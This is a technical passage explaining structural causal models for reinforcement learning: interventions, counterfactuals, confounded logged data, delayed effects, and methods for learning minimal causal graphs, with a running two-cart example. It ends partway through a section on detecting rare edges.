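# Structural causal models for reinforcement learning: learning minimal causal models of environments

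## Background: reinforcement learning and structural causal models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program, learns from rewards which actions to take. A structural causal model describes a system as a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and some noise. An agent can learn such a model to predict what its environment will do next. Most of the time, most things in an environment don't affect each other, and a causal model records which ones do. In *Structural Causal Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Luczkow (2020) asked whether an agent can learn the smallest model of this kind. Luczkow concluded that a single causal graph for a whole environment is usually larger than necessary, and proposed learning a separate graph for each time step.

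### Agents, environments and models

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function T takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution over next states. The reward function R assigns a number to each transition, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action from the current state, either deterministically or at random. At each step, the agent in state s chooses action a using π, the environment draws the next state s' from T(s, a), and the agent receives the reward R(s, a, s'). The agent seeks the policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a sum of 10.

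"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent sees only part of the state, for example because a robot's camera covers only one corner of a room, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, and the policy must choose actions based on observations rather than the full state.

In most environments of interest, the state is a list, such as the positions and velocities of several objects. A state split into named components like this is called a factored state. The rest of this report relies on this split because it lets us ask which components affect which. With an undivided state, we could ask little except whether the state s affects the next state s', which it nearly always does.

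Model-based reinforcement learning learns a function that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. A planner feeds this function its own outputs to simulate sequences of states and actions (rollouts), then picks the actions whose rollouts earn the most reward. Model-free methods learn directly which action is best, without a model. Planning had famous success in Go, where the rules supply the model and it doesn't have to be learned. Luczkow wrote in 2020 that model-based methods were less common in practice, mostly because it is difficult to learn a model efficiently.

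### Two carts on a track

The example that runs through the following sections is this reference's own construction. Cart 1 stands at cell x of a straight track and cart 2 at cell y, further right. The agent's action a is 1 (drive cart 1 one cell to the right) or 0 (do nothing). The next positions are

x' = x + a

y' = y + a(1 + u) if y = x + 1, and y' = y otherwise,

where u is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. So cart 1 affects cart 2 only by bumping into it, and a bump sends cart 2 two cells along nine times in ten and one cell along the rest of the time. Starting positions are uniform over the 45 pairs in cells 0 to 9 with cart 2 to the right of cart 1. In 9 of those pairs, one fifth, the carts are in contact. The track continues beyond cell 9, which means that no wall complicates the rules. They leave the reward open, since the causal questions here concern the transitions.

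### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of variables vᵢ, a directed acyclic graph over them, one function fᵢ for each variable and one noise term νᵢ for each variable, such that

vᵢ = fᵢ(parents(vᵢ), νᵢ).

The parents of a variable are the nodes with an arrow into it, and they are its direct causes. "Acyclic" means that no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. In this framework, one variable causes another if it is an input to the function that computes the other. Luczkow adopts the framework because a neural network can stand in for a function. The arrows into a variable together represent one function, rather than each representing its own. For example, if C = A + 2B, the arrows from A and B together represent the function that computes C.

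*Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the emphasis on direct causes with an example about scurvy. Eating fruit raises a sailor's intake of vitamin C, which prevents scurvy. Fruit is therefore an indirect cause in this example, not a parent. Once vitamin C intake is fixed, eating fruit has no further effect, so it does not appear in the equation for scurvy.

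Definitions of a structural causal model differ on whether the noise terms must be independent. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, require them to be jointly independent. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, let several functions share a noise term. The shared term is a hidden common cause, or confounder, and they mark it with a two-headed arrow. The statements below about graphs and independence assume jointly independent noise.

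For the carts, x' has the parents x and a, while y' has the parents x, y and a, with u as its noise. This gives five arrows from the current components and action to the next components. The starting positions x and y are dependent because cart 2 must start to the right of cart 1. Their common cause is a single random draw of the starting pair.

Causal graphs without cycles can still represent variables that affect each other, if each variable has a time index. For example, the Earth and the Moon pull on each other, so each one's position affects the other's position a moment later. Every arrow points forward in time, so the graph has no cycles.

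### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

An SCM supports three kinds of question, which Bareinboim and colleagues associate with seeing, doing and imagining.

The functions and the noise together determine a joint distribution over all the variables, and an observation is a sample from it. Suppose an agent drives cart 1 forward (a = 1) only when the carts are in contact, and we log the first step of many runs. Cart 2 moves in every logged step where a = 1, so the observed probability that cart 2 moves, given a = 1, is 1.

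An intervention sets a variable from outside. To compute the effect of do(a = 1), we delete every arrow into a, fix a at 1, leave the other functions unchanged and recompute the distribution. From a random start the carts are in contact in 9 of 45 cases, so under do(a = 1) cart 2 moves with probability 0.2. The corresponding probability in the log was 1 because contact influenced both the action and the movement. Replacing the function for a with a new rule instead of a constant is also an intervention, and in this sense Deng and colleagues treat a policy as a "soft" intervention on the action.

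An analyst who has the full state can correct the bias in the log by comparing only cases with the same x and y, because the logged policy used nothing but x and y. This fails when an unrecorded variable influenced the action, and Bareinboim and colleagues construct an MDP in which the failure is severe. A store's stock S is 0 or 1, the manager's order X is 0 or 1, and an unrecorded operating error U₁ equals 1 with probability 0.9. The operation ⊕ returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The manager's order is X = S ⊕ U₁ and the day's profit is Y = S ⊕ X ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₃, where U₃ is a price fluctuation that equals 1 with probability 0.1. In the manager's records the two copies of U₁ cancel and Y equals U₃, so the expected profit is 0.1 whatever the stock and the order, and ordering appears to make no difference. If an outside agent sets X, U₁ no longer cancels. With S = 0, the expected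 profit is 0.82 under do(X = 0) and 0.18 under do(X = 1). The policy of setting X equal to S earns an expected discounted total of 8.2 at γ = 0.9, against 1 for the manager. The example is artificial, but it shows that an accurate table of logged transitions can be useless for choosing actions.

A counterfactual concerns one particular outcome and asks how it would have differed. It keeps the noise behind that outcome and changes something else. Suppose the carts start at cells 4 and 5, the agent drives cart 1 forward and cart 2 ends at cell 6. It moved only one cell, so u was 0. Had the carts stood at 5 and 6, with everything else as it was, cart 2 would have ended at cell 7 for certain. A fresh push from 5 and 6 is a different matter, since it sends cart 2 to cell 8 with probability 0.9. (A later section gives the general method of calculation.)

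Two models can agree at one of these levels and differ at the next. For example, one model might draw A from a standard normal distribution and set B = 2A, while another draws B from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4 and sets A = B/2. No amount of observational data can distinguish them. If an intervention sets B to 10, however, A keeps its original distribution in the first model but becomes 5 in the second.

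The carts show the same gap one level up. Let w be a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and let u be 1 whenever w is below 0.9. A rival model uses the same rule when x is even, but when x is odd it sets u to 1 whenever w is at least 0.1. Both models make u equal to 1 with probability 0.9 in every cell, so they predict the same distribution of outcomes for every experiment. But they disagree about what would have happened after the short push from cell 4 if the carts had stood one cell further on. The short push implies that w was at least 0.9, and x would have been odd, so the rival model puts cart 2 at cell 8, while the first model puts it at cell 7. Deng and colleagues cite a general result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, by which the ability to answer questions at one level almost never extends to the levels above it.

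Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish models by the inferences they support. A purely statistical model predicts well as long as conditions stay the same. A distribution together with its causal graph can also be used to predict the effects of interventions. Counterfactuals require the functions and noise terms of a full SCM. In reinforcement learning, they warn, practitioners sometimes describe a Q-function, which gives the expected return from taking an action in a state, as counterfactual. It is closer to an intervention, which is why agents can estimate it from data.

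### Reading independences off a graph

The graph of an SCM constrains the data even when the functions are unknown, and the tool for extracting the constraints is d-separation. Consider a path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A set C of other nodes blocks the path if one of two things holds at some node on it:

- the node is in C, and the path runs through it as a chain (→ node →) or a fork (← node →);
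- the node is a collider (→ node ←), and neither it nor any of its descendants is in C.

C d-separates A from B if it blocks every path between them. In the cart graph, x and a together d-separate y from x', because every path from y reaches x' through x or a, and conditioning on both blocks it.

Colliders behave the opposite way to chains and forks, because conditioning on a common effect can make independent causes dependent. If a coin toss chooses the action, a and x are independent, but they become dependent once we know their common effect y'. For example, if we know that cart 2 started at cell 4 and stayed there, and that the agent drove cart 1 forward, then x cannot have been 3, because cart 2 would have moved.

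The global Markov property links the graph to probabilities:

if C d-separates A from B in the graph, then A is independent of B given C in the distribution.

The distribution of an SCM always has this property with respect to the SCM's own graph. (The Markov restriction in an MDP is a special case, in which the next state is independent of the past given the current state and action.) The joint distribution therefore splits into one factor per variable, P(vᵢ | parents(vᵢ)). For the carts, P(x', y' | x, y, a) = P(x' | x, a) · P(y' | x, y, a).

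Faithfulness is the converse:

if A is independent of B given C in the distribution, then C d-separates A from B in the graph.

Faithfulness is not guaranteed. Let B = A + ν₁ and C = 2A − 2B + ν₂. Substituting gives C = −2ν₁ + ν₂, so A and C are independent even though A causes C along two paths whose effects cancel. Luczkow calls such models fairly pathological and notes that it is common to assume them away. That is reasonable when the coefficients are picked at random, but reinforcement learning environments can break faithfulness in a more ordinary way, by being deterministic. Given x' and a, x can only equal x' − a, so it is independent of everything else, including y. Yet x and y share the starting draw, and neither x' nor a lies on that path to block it. Many simulated environments are deterministic in this way, so methods that rely on faithfulness deserve some suspicion there.

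### Causal minimality

The Markov property alone does not favour small graphs. A graph with every possible arrow implies no independences, and so no distribution can contradict it. Causal minimality supplies what is missing. A distribution is causally minimal with respect to a graph G if it has the Markov property with respect to G but not with respect to any proper subgraph of G. Put in terms of single arrows, a Markovian distribution is minimal exactly when there is no variable vᵢ with a parent vₚ such that

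vᵢ is independent of vₚ given the other parents of vᵢ.

As Luczkow observes, no function in a minimal SCM can then be constant, almost everywhere, in one of its inputs.

If a coin toss again chooses the cart action, adding an arrow from y to x' would preserve the Markov property but violate minimality, because cart 1 moves the same way wherever cart 2 is. The arrow from x to y' has to stay because, with y = 4 and a = 1, cart 2 moves exactly when x = 3. This holds even though the arrow makes a difference in only a fifth of the starting positions, and then only if the agent acts. Deciding whether a graph without that arrow can be minimal at one time step requires a separate definition, given later.

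Minimality is weaker than faithfulness. The cancelling model above is unfaithful but still minimal, because A and C become dependent once B is fixed. Which graph is minimal also depends on the policy that collected the data. Under the policy that acts only on contact, x and y completely determine a, so a adds no information about y' once x and y are known, and the minimal graph for that data omits the arrow from a to y'. An agent planning with this graph would conclude that its actions never move cart 2.

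A smaller causal model might help an agent for three reasons. First, it has fewer relations to learn. A table for x' needs 18 rows if its parents are x and a, and 90 if y is also a parent. Second, it should be robust to irrelevant changes. Deng and colleagues give background colour as an example of a variable that a policy should ignore, and if a model has no arrow from colour to any other variable, a change in colour does not affect its other predictions. Schölkopf and colleagues similarly argue that an agent in a new environment may need to relearn only the few mechanisms that differ. Third, a causal model can answer what-if questions, which bear directly on the choice between actions. These arguments do not yet show that a smaller model helps. Given enough data and an unchanged environment, a model with superfluous arrows can predict just as well, and a model can answer what-if questions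 because its arrows are causal, however many it has.

### Time order and the distance between graphs

Learning a graph from observations alone normally leaves the direction of some arrows undetermined. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C both imply only that A is independent of C given B, so observational data cannot distinguish them. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. This happens exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a collider whose two parents have no arrow between them.

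Time order removes the ambiguity if every arrow runs from one time step to a later one. The connections then fix the directions, because an arrow between x and x' can only point to x'. Luczkow states this as a theorem about time-series SCMs, whose arrows and functions repeat from step to step. The theorem is that a time-series SCM without same-step arrows is the only member of its Markov equivalence class. Any same-step arrows must still be directed as in an ordinary SCM.

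The condition matters even for two carts. Since cart 1 always starts to the left of cart 2, x' = y holds exactly when the carts were in contact and the agent acted. One could therefore compute y' from y, x' and u alone. The resulting graph has a same-step arrow from x' to y' and yields the same observations with four arrows instead of the original five. However, setting cart 1's next position by hand changes y' in the four-arrow model but not in the five-arrow model. The five-arrow graph is the true one by construction, and also by convention, because the following sections exclude same-step arrows.

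To score a learned graph against the true one, researchers often use the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges by which the two differ. If Gᵢⱼ is 1 when G has an arrow from i to j and 0 when it does not, then

SHD(G, H) = Σᵢⱼ |Gᵢⱼ − Hᵢⱼ|.

Conventions differ on whether a reversed arrow adds one or two to the distance, but this doesn't matter here because time-ordered arrows cannot be reversed. In the cart example, six arrows are possible, from x, y and a to x' and y', and the true graph has five of them. The full graph is therefore at distance 1 from the true graph, and the empty graph is at distance 5. Removing only the arrow from x to y' from the true graph also gives a distance of 1. However, a model that uses the full graph can still predict every transition correctly, while a model without that arrow cannot predict whether an action will move cart 2.

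## Writing an environment as a structural causal model

To write an environment as an SCM, a modeller has to choose the variables, the length of a time step, where randomness enters, and how to treat the agent's policy and reward. The rules of the two-cart example determined most of these choices, but the rules of a video game or a robot's workshop usually leave more of them open. Some choices produce a correct but useless model. Luczkow's first construction is one such model because it treats the whole state as a single variable.

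### Repeating the graph over time

An environment runs for many steps, so its SCM needs a copy of each variable for each step. Luczkow uses a time-series SCM, whose variables carry a component index i and a time index t. It meets three conditions:

- no arrow runs backwards in time;
- if an arrow runs from vᵢ at time t to vⱼ at time t', the same arrow appears between every other pair of times with the same gap;
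- the function that computes vᵢ is the same at every time.

A diagram of one step then represents every step. In one of Luczkow's examples, three variables follow the rules x₁' = x₁ + x₂, x₂' = x₂x₃ and x₃' = exp(x₃). The same five arrows describe the dependencies at every step, and x₃ influences x₁ only after two steps, through x₂.

The length of a step affects which arrows the graph needs. Suppose cart 1 can run into cart 2, which then runs into cart 3. If steps are short enough that the collisions fall in different steps, the graph needs only the arrows from cart 1 to cart 2 and from cart 2 to cart 3. If both collisions fit into one step, the next position of cart 3 depends on the current position of cart 1, so the graph also needs an arrow from cart 1 to cart 3, even though they never touch. Both graphs are correct for their step lengths.

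### Turning any MDP into an SCM

Luczkow proves that a time-series SCM can represent any MDP. The model has one variable for the state, one for the action and one for the reward at each time. An MDP supplies a distribution T(s, a) over next states, while an SCM needs a function and a noise term, so the proof has to turn the distribution into a function. It does this with the inverse of the cumulative distribution function. Let F(z) be the probability, under T(s, a), that the next state is at most z. Draw ν uniformly between 0 and 1 and set

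s' = f(s, a, ν) = F⁻¹(ν),

where F⁻¹(ν) is the smallest z for which F(z) is at least ν. Then s' is at most z exactly when ν is at most F(z), which happens with probability F(z). So s' has the distribution T(s, a), as required. A second uniform noise term does the same job for the reward.

For instance, if the carts are at cells 4 and 5 and the agent pushes, the next state is (5, 6) with probability 0.1 and (5, 7) with probability 0.9. If (5, 6) comes first in the order, its cumulative probability is 0.1, so any ν up to 0.1 gives the short push and any larger ν gives the long one.

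"At most" makes sense only if the states have an order, a condition Luczkow does not state. If there are finitely many states, any numbering works. If the state is a vector of real numbers, one can draw its components one at a time, each from its distribution given the components already drawn. The numbering doesn't affect the probabilities, but it determines which noise values lead to which outcomes. One MDP therefore has many SCMs, which can give different counterfactuals.

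In the plain construction, actions are noise variables without parents. For an agent with a fixed policy, Luczkow adds an arrow from the state to the action. For an agent that is still learning, the policy also becomes a variable, with arrows from every variable in the previous step. The thesis is about transitions, so it mostly leaves the policy out. This is convenient because the function for s' stays the same when the agent changes its policy.

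The reward R(s, a, s') takes the next state as an input, so the arrow from that state to the reward joins two variables with the same time index, as does the arrow from the state to the action. These same-step arrows are not a problem, because the state always comes before the action and the reward always comes last. The ban on same-step arrows matters only among the components of the state. Luczkow also suggests including the discount factor by multiplying the reward function by γᵗ. That would make the function change from step to step, contrary to the third condition above, so it seems better to leave discounting outside the model. Bareinboim and colleagues do this. Their SCM generates reward signals, and a separate function, such as a discounted sum, scores them.

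The construction shows that SCMs are general enough for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't make anything easier to learn. Learning f means learning T(s, a) for every state and action, which is the problem model-based reinforcement learning started with. Luczkow notes this, and also that most MDPs need every arrow in this graph, so the graph is usually minimal. Minimality is of little use here because the state is a single variable, which nearly always affects the next state.

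### What splitting the state adds and assumes

Splitting the state into components gives each one its own function and noise term, and the graph can then omit arrows between components. In Luczkow's example, the walls and floors of a video game affect other objects, but nothing affects them.

The saving depends on how many arrows are missing. With ten components of ten possible values each and two actions, a table for the undivided state needs 20 billion rows, each listing probabilities for 10 billion next states. If each component depends only on itself, one other component and the action, ten tables of 200 rows are enough. For the two carts, there is almost no saving, because the next position of cart 2 depends on everything.

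If the noise terms are independent and no arrows run within a step, the split model requires the components of the next state to be independent given the current state and action, as x' and y' were for the carts. The one-block construction does not require this, so Luczkow's theorem about arbitrary MDPs does not carry over to split states, although the thesis moves from one to the other with no mention of the change.

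Suppose a gust of wind blows in half of all steps and pushes both carts one extra cell. A split model with independent noise gets the probabilities for each cart right, but it gives probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations, including the two that never happen, in which only one cart gets the extra push. If a sensor measures the gust before the carts move, the modeller can add it as another state component, which makes it a common parent instead of common noise. Otherwise the modeller has to add a same-step arrow or a shared noise term, or merge the two carts into one component and lose the saving from splitting them.

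Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) state such assumptions explicitly in *DECHRL*, a method for agents whose actions take effect after a delay. They assume that there are no causal effects within a time step, that there are no hidden confounders, and that each component evolves independently given the action. Taken literally, the last assumption would prevent one component from affecting another. Their causal graphs allow such effects, so they presumably mean independence given the parents.

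### Are actions interventions?

Luczkow argues that an agent's actions are not interventions, even though the agent stands outside its environment and changes it. An intervention on the action deletes every arrow into it, whereas a policy that reads the state adds an arrow from the state to the action. On this view, an agent that affects its environment only through its actions performs no interventions. Luczkow adds that calling actions interventions would add nothing to planning anyway, because an ordinary rollout is enough to work out what would happen if the agent took a different action.

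Real interventions would then have to come from something other than the agent's actions. Luczkow's candidates include editing a register in the simulator's memory, changing the program's code, and editing an attribute of an object in the game, perhaps with a check that the resulting state is legal. Practical environments rarely allow such changes. In studies that compare an agent with human learners, the ability to make them would also give the agent a tool that the humans lack.

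Bareinboim and colleagues use the wider definition mentioned earlier, which also counts replacing the action's function with a new rule π as an intervention, written do(π). The rule may depend on other variables, as long as the action doesn't affect them. Bareinboim and colleagues also describe each decision as setting the action to a constant. The agent observes the state, selects a value a for the action, and performs do(a).

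Much of this disagreement is about how to define a word. On either definition, the graph of an agent following its policy has an arrow from the state to the action. But the wider definition highlights a possibility that Luczkow's argument omits, which is that the rule that produced the data may differ from the rule the agent will follow. If the old rule depended on variables that the model lacks, rollouts from that model can be wrong.

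Zhao and colleagues use the word "intervention" even more loosely. To find out what follows when the agent has wood, for example, they have a trained policy collect some, because nobody can set that variable directly in an unknown environment. They count the result as an intervention on having wood. Neither definition covers this, because the usual causes of having wood are still at work. They warn that the changes seen afterwards are not necessarily effects of the wood, and they use the fitted model to identify which ones are.

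### When conditioning on an action equals intervening on it

With a fully observed state, the definition makes no difference to the transition probabilities. Let s' = f(s, a, ν), and let the action be a = π(s, ε), where ε is the policy's own randomness. Assume that ν is independent of s and ε together. It is then also independent of s and a together, so

P(s' | s, a) = P(f(s, a, ν) = s') = P(s' | s, do(a)).

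The first step holds because s and a contain no information about ν. The second holds because do(a) fixes the action and changes neither f nor ν. Any policy that reads only the recorded state therefore yields data with the right transition probabilities, and an agent can learn a model from that data without using causal concepts. Luczkow is right that a normal rollout is enough in this setting.

However, the equation helps only with states and actions that occur together in the data. The policy that pushes only on contact never pushes from 36 of the 45 starting positions. The correction described earlier compares logged cases with the same x and y, so there are no pushes to compare at those positions.

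If the policy instead pushes with probability 0.9 on contact and 0.1 otherwise, pushes make up 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 of first steps, and cart 2 moves in 0.18/0.26, or 69%, of them. Inverse propensity weighting recovers the effect of do(a = 1) by weighting each logged push by one over the probability with which the policy chose it. The pushes on contact then have a total weight of 0.18/0.9 = 0.2, and the other pushes have a total weight of 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. Cart 2 therefore moves in a weighted share of 0.2, which is the correct answer. For a sequence of actions, the weight is the product over steps of the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the old policy's.

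Bareinboim and colleagues give conditions, known as "no unmeasured confounding", under which the method works. The recorded history must contain every variable in the model that the old policy used, and any other influence on the action must be independent of the noise in the rest of the system. They illustrate the method with an artificial model of a two-stage treatment for alcohol dependence, in which the best plan starts with behavioural therapy and then adds medication. The expected outcome of this plan is 0.6757 when estimated by reweighting records from a different policy, and 0.6758 when calculated directly from the model.

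### Logs with hidden causes

The equality fails when an unrecorded variable influences both the action and the outcome. Let H be a fair coin that the log omits. The logged action copies H, and the next state equals H, so the action has no effect on anything. In the log, a = 1 occurs only when H = 1, and therefore

P(s' = 1 | a = 1) = 1.

Setting the action from outside leaves the coin alone, and therefore

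P(s' = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 0.5.

The derivation above fails because H, the noise term for s', also determines a. A planner that relies on this log will choose a = 1 every time and reach s' = 1 half the time, even with more data of the same kind.

That planner is too optimistic, but no other action would do better. An example in Bareinboim and colleagues' paper shows that logged data can also lead a planner to choose the worse action. At a clinic, patients' ages, rescaled to a variable U, are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients with U of at least 0.8 and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers under treatment 0 if U is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if U is below 0.4 − Δ. With Δ = 0.1, the records show recovery rates of 0% for treatment 0 and 37.5% for treatment 1. But 40% of patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0, compared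 with 30% if everyone received treatment 1. Treatment 0 looks useless in the records because only the oldest patients get it, and neither treatment helps them. Adding ages to the records wouldn't fix this, since no two patients of the same age received different treatments.

Such a log may show no sign of a problem. In the inventory example from the previous section, the manager's records satisfy the Markov property, and so does the data from an outside agent that sets the orders itself. Each dataset defines a valid MDP, but the two MDPs have different transitions and profits. After a day with no stock and no order, the store is full the next day with probability 0.1 in the manager's records. If the outside agent makes the same decision, the probability is 0.82. All policies have the same value in the MDP built from the records, so a planner could choose the policy that sets the order to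 the opposite of the stock. In the actual store, that policy would earn a discounted total of 1.8, while the best policy would earn 8.2.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any SCM with their causal diagram for MDPs, another SCM with the same diagram has the same logged transition probabilities and expected rewards but responds differently to interventions. Luczkow's construction avoids the problem by assuming that the noise that affects the next state is independent of the action. If it were applied to transition probabilities from the manager's records, it would produce an SCM that mispredicts how the store responds to interventions.

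The framework of Bareinboim and colleagues, which dates back to at least a December 2024 technical report, therefore makes the origin of the data part of the problem. A "causal decision model" combines an SCM, a reward function and a policy space, which lists the actions the agent controls and the variables it can read before each one. In practice the agent doesn't know the SCM, so a learning task instead specifies whether the agent watches or acts and what it may assume about the causes. In online learning the agent acts and needs no causal assumptions, while in off-policy learning it watches someone else and assumes there is no unmeasured confounding. If that assumption is too strong, the agent may instead have a causal graph, which sometimes shows that the recorded variables are enough to correct the bias from confounding.

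### Hidden state and delayed effects

When an agent gathers its own data, other people's hidden reasons for acting can't confound the data, but the agent's own memory can. Suppose the coin H is visible only briefly, and the agent remembers it and later chooses the matching action. A model that predicts s' from only the current observation and action will attribute the coin's effect to the action. Giving the model every input that the policy uses, including remembered ones, prevents this error.

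Leaving out history can also directly reduce reward. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, the first state is a fair coin toss, and the outcome is 1 exactly when the second action differs from that state. A policy that uses only the second state earns 0.5 on average, while one that uses the first state can earn 1.

Delays are a special case of missing history. Suppose the motor of cart 1 responds two steps late, so that the cart's position at time t + 1 depends on the action at time t − 2. If the agent acts at random, a one-step graph will have no arrow from the action to x', and cart 1 will appear to move by chance. Adding the last two actions to the state solves the problem but multiplies the number of states by 4. With a delay of eight steps, the factor would be 256.

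Zhao and colleagues instead use arrows that span several steps, which the definition of a time-series SCM allows. They fit a separate SCM for each lag, from one step up to some maximum, so the late motor would appear as an arrow in the lag-3 graph. With M state components and N action components, each lag has M(M + N) possible arrows, so the total grows only in proportion to the maximum lag. Because the delays in their environments are random, they also estimate a probability distribution over lags for each effect.

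They tested this on crafting tasks in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft and on tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, with random delays of up to 4 or 8 steps. On a task that ends with mining silver, agents that used the learned delay distribution mastered subgoals more efficiently than agents that had past steps added to the state or agents that assumed a fixed delay. A version that reduces computation by modelling only every fourth lag still performed well in the Minecraft environment with delays of up to 30 steps. The tests favoured the method in some respects, because the environments supplied clean, symbolic variables and all the causes of a given effect shared one delay distribution, as the model assumes. Zhao and colleagues also exclude effects that build up gradually from many causes over time.

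### From pixels to objects

Many environments provide images instead of a list of objects. Luczkow argues that predicting causal relationships between all pixels is probably too complex. An image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 pixels, so there are about 50 million possible arrows from one frame to the next.

Pixels also violate the assumption of independent noise. Suppose cart 2's track is a strip of pixels, with one lit pixel where the cart stands. After a push from cells 4 and 5, pixel 6 lights up with probability 0.1 and pixel 7 with probability 0.9, but never both. A model with independent noise for each pixel would light both with probability 0.09 and neither with probability 0.09, so 18% of its predictions would show cart 2 in two places or not at all.

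Luczkow suggests finding the variables with an object detector or an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. An object-centred encoder outputs a short list of vectors, ideally one for each object. These vectors can be components of a causal graph, and the same function can be applied to many similar objects. Some encoders rely on people to identify the objects. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, OC-STORM, that uses a pretrained segmentation network and a small number of hand-labelled examples.

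The CausalDreamer system learns its components. An encoder turns each observation into a set of nodes, and the nodes exchange messages to predict what happens next. On simulated control tasks, it generally outperformed three other methods, including DreamerV3, a widely used agent that plans with a learned model. Random delays reduced its performance much less than that of the others, and what it learned on one task sped up learning on related ones.

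Such results are evidence that the nodes are useful, but not that they are the causal variables. For example, an encoder could output p = x + y and q = y − x for the two carts. Since p and q determine x and y, they can be used to reconstruct every image and make equally good predictions. But the random size of a push now affects both p' and q', so their noise is no longer independent. Changing q while holding p fixed would also move both carts.

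A low reconstruction or prediction error therefore doesn't identify the right pair of variables. For the carts, requiring independent noise would rule out p and q. In other cases, labels or interventions on one object at a time might identify the right variables. No one has proven that encoders trained on realistic images recover the causal variables, even when an agent using those encoders performs well.

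## Learning one causal graph for the whole environment

Once the state has been divided into components, an agent can learn which of them affect which. An environment-level graph can have an edge from each current component, and from the action, to each component at the next time step. For the two carts, that gives 6 possible edges and therefore 64 possible graphs. For a simulated robot arm discussed below, which has 23 components, it gives 552 possible edges and 2⁵⁵² possible graphs, too many to score one by one. Because every edge runs forward in time, the graph cannot contain a cycle, so a method can choose the parents of each next-step component separately. That still leaves about 17 million possible parent sets for each component of the arm.

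Most methods use neural networks to avoid this search. The agent collects transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. For each component of the next state, a network learns to predict its value from the action and the components of the current state. A mask, a list of zeros and ones, hides some of these inputs from the network. If hiding an input makes the predictions clearly worse, the method keeps the edge from that input to the predicted component. Otherwise it deletes the edge. The finished model predicts each component only from its remaining parents.

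Methods differ mainly in how they set the mask. Some test each edge separately, while others add a penalty for each edge and learn the mask together with the prediction model.

### Testing one edge at a time

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, test edges with a quantity called conditional mutual information (CMI). For the edge from component sᵢ to the next value s'ⱼ, it is

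CMIᵢⱼ = E[log p(s'ⱼ | s, a) − log p(s'ⱼ | s without sᵢ, a)],

where E is the average over transitions. The CMI measures how much the predictions improve, on average, when sᵢ joins the other inputs. It is zero exactly when s'ⱼ is independent of sᵢ given all the others. Their method, Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), keeps an edge if its CMI is at least a threshold ε. To test an edge from the action, CDL hides the action instead of sᵢ.

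Suppose that cart 2 stands at cell 9 and the agent drives cart 1 forward. Cart 1 is equally likely to be in any of nine cells, so the carts are in contact with probability 1/9. If they are, a model that uses x gives the observed outcome nine times the probability that a model without x gives it, a gain of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. If they are not, the probabilities are 1 and 8/9, and the gain is 0.17 bits. The average gain is 3.17 × 1/9 + 0.17 × 8/9 = 0.50 bits. For any contact probability p, the same calculation gives the binary entropy of p:

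H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If a coin toss chooses the action, averaging over all 45 starting pairs and the random length of a push gives these values for the six possible edges:

| Edge | CMI in bits |
|---|---|
| x → x' | 2.53 |
| a → x' | 1.00 |
| y → x' | 0 |
| y → y' | 2.34 |
| x → y' | 0.32 |
| a → y' | 0.20 |

The value for y → y' is the average of 2.53 bits when the agent does nothing and 2.15 bits when it drives cart 1 forward. The second figure is lower because a bumped cart 2 can end up in the same cell as one that started further along and stayed there. Any threshold between 0 and 0.20 recovers the true graph. The values here are exact, but an agent can only estimate them from data. CDL needs a threshold because the agent's estimate for y → x' would usually differ slightly from zero.

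Wang and colleagues prove that a positive CMI implies a real edge. They assume, as in the previous section, that the agent observes the whole state, no edges run within a step, and the components evolve independently given the current state and action. They also assume that each component affects its own next value, and that the distribution is Markovian and faithful to the graph. The theorem doesn't cover deleting an edge because its CMI is zero, which relies on faithfulness.

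That step fails when some components determine another. Suppose the state lists the gap g = y − x alongside x and y. Any two of the three determine the third, so hiding any one of them loses no information. The edges from x, y and g into y' then all have a CMI of zero, and the test deletes them all, although the action alone predicts y' poorly. Wang and colleagues give the practical example of a robot arm whose state includes both its joint angles and the position of its hand.

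Computing every CMI directly would take a separate network for each pair of components, or 900 networks for a state with 30 components. CDL needs only 30, one to predict each component's next value. Each network turns every input into its own list of numbers, called a feature. It then takes the largest value at each position across the features and makes its prediction from the result. To hide an input, CDL sets every number in its feature to −∞, so that none of them can be the largest. The same network can therefore predict with all inputs, with one input missing, or with the parents only.

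Each update trains the network to predict from all inputs and from all but one randomly chosen input. Every tenth update also trains it to predict from the current parents. CDL estimates the CMI on the 10% of the data held out from training, because on the training data an irrelevant input could appear useful if the network had used it to memorise particular transitions.

### Rare edges

If cart 2 is instead at cell 1,000 and cart 1 can start anywhere to its left, a push makes contact with probability 0.001. A contact yields a gain of 9.97 bits, but contacts are so rare that the CMI given a push is only about 0.011 bits, or 0.008 in natural logarithms. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a successor to CDL, uses a threshold of 0.02, which removes the edge from x to y' in either unit. In bits, the edge is kept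 only if at least 1 push in about 520 makes contact, or 1 in about 230 if the agent pushes only half the time.

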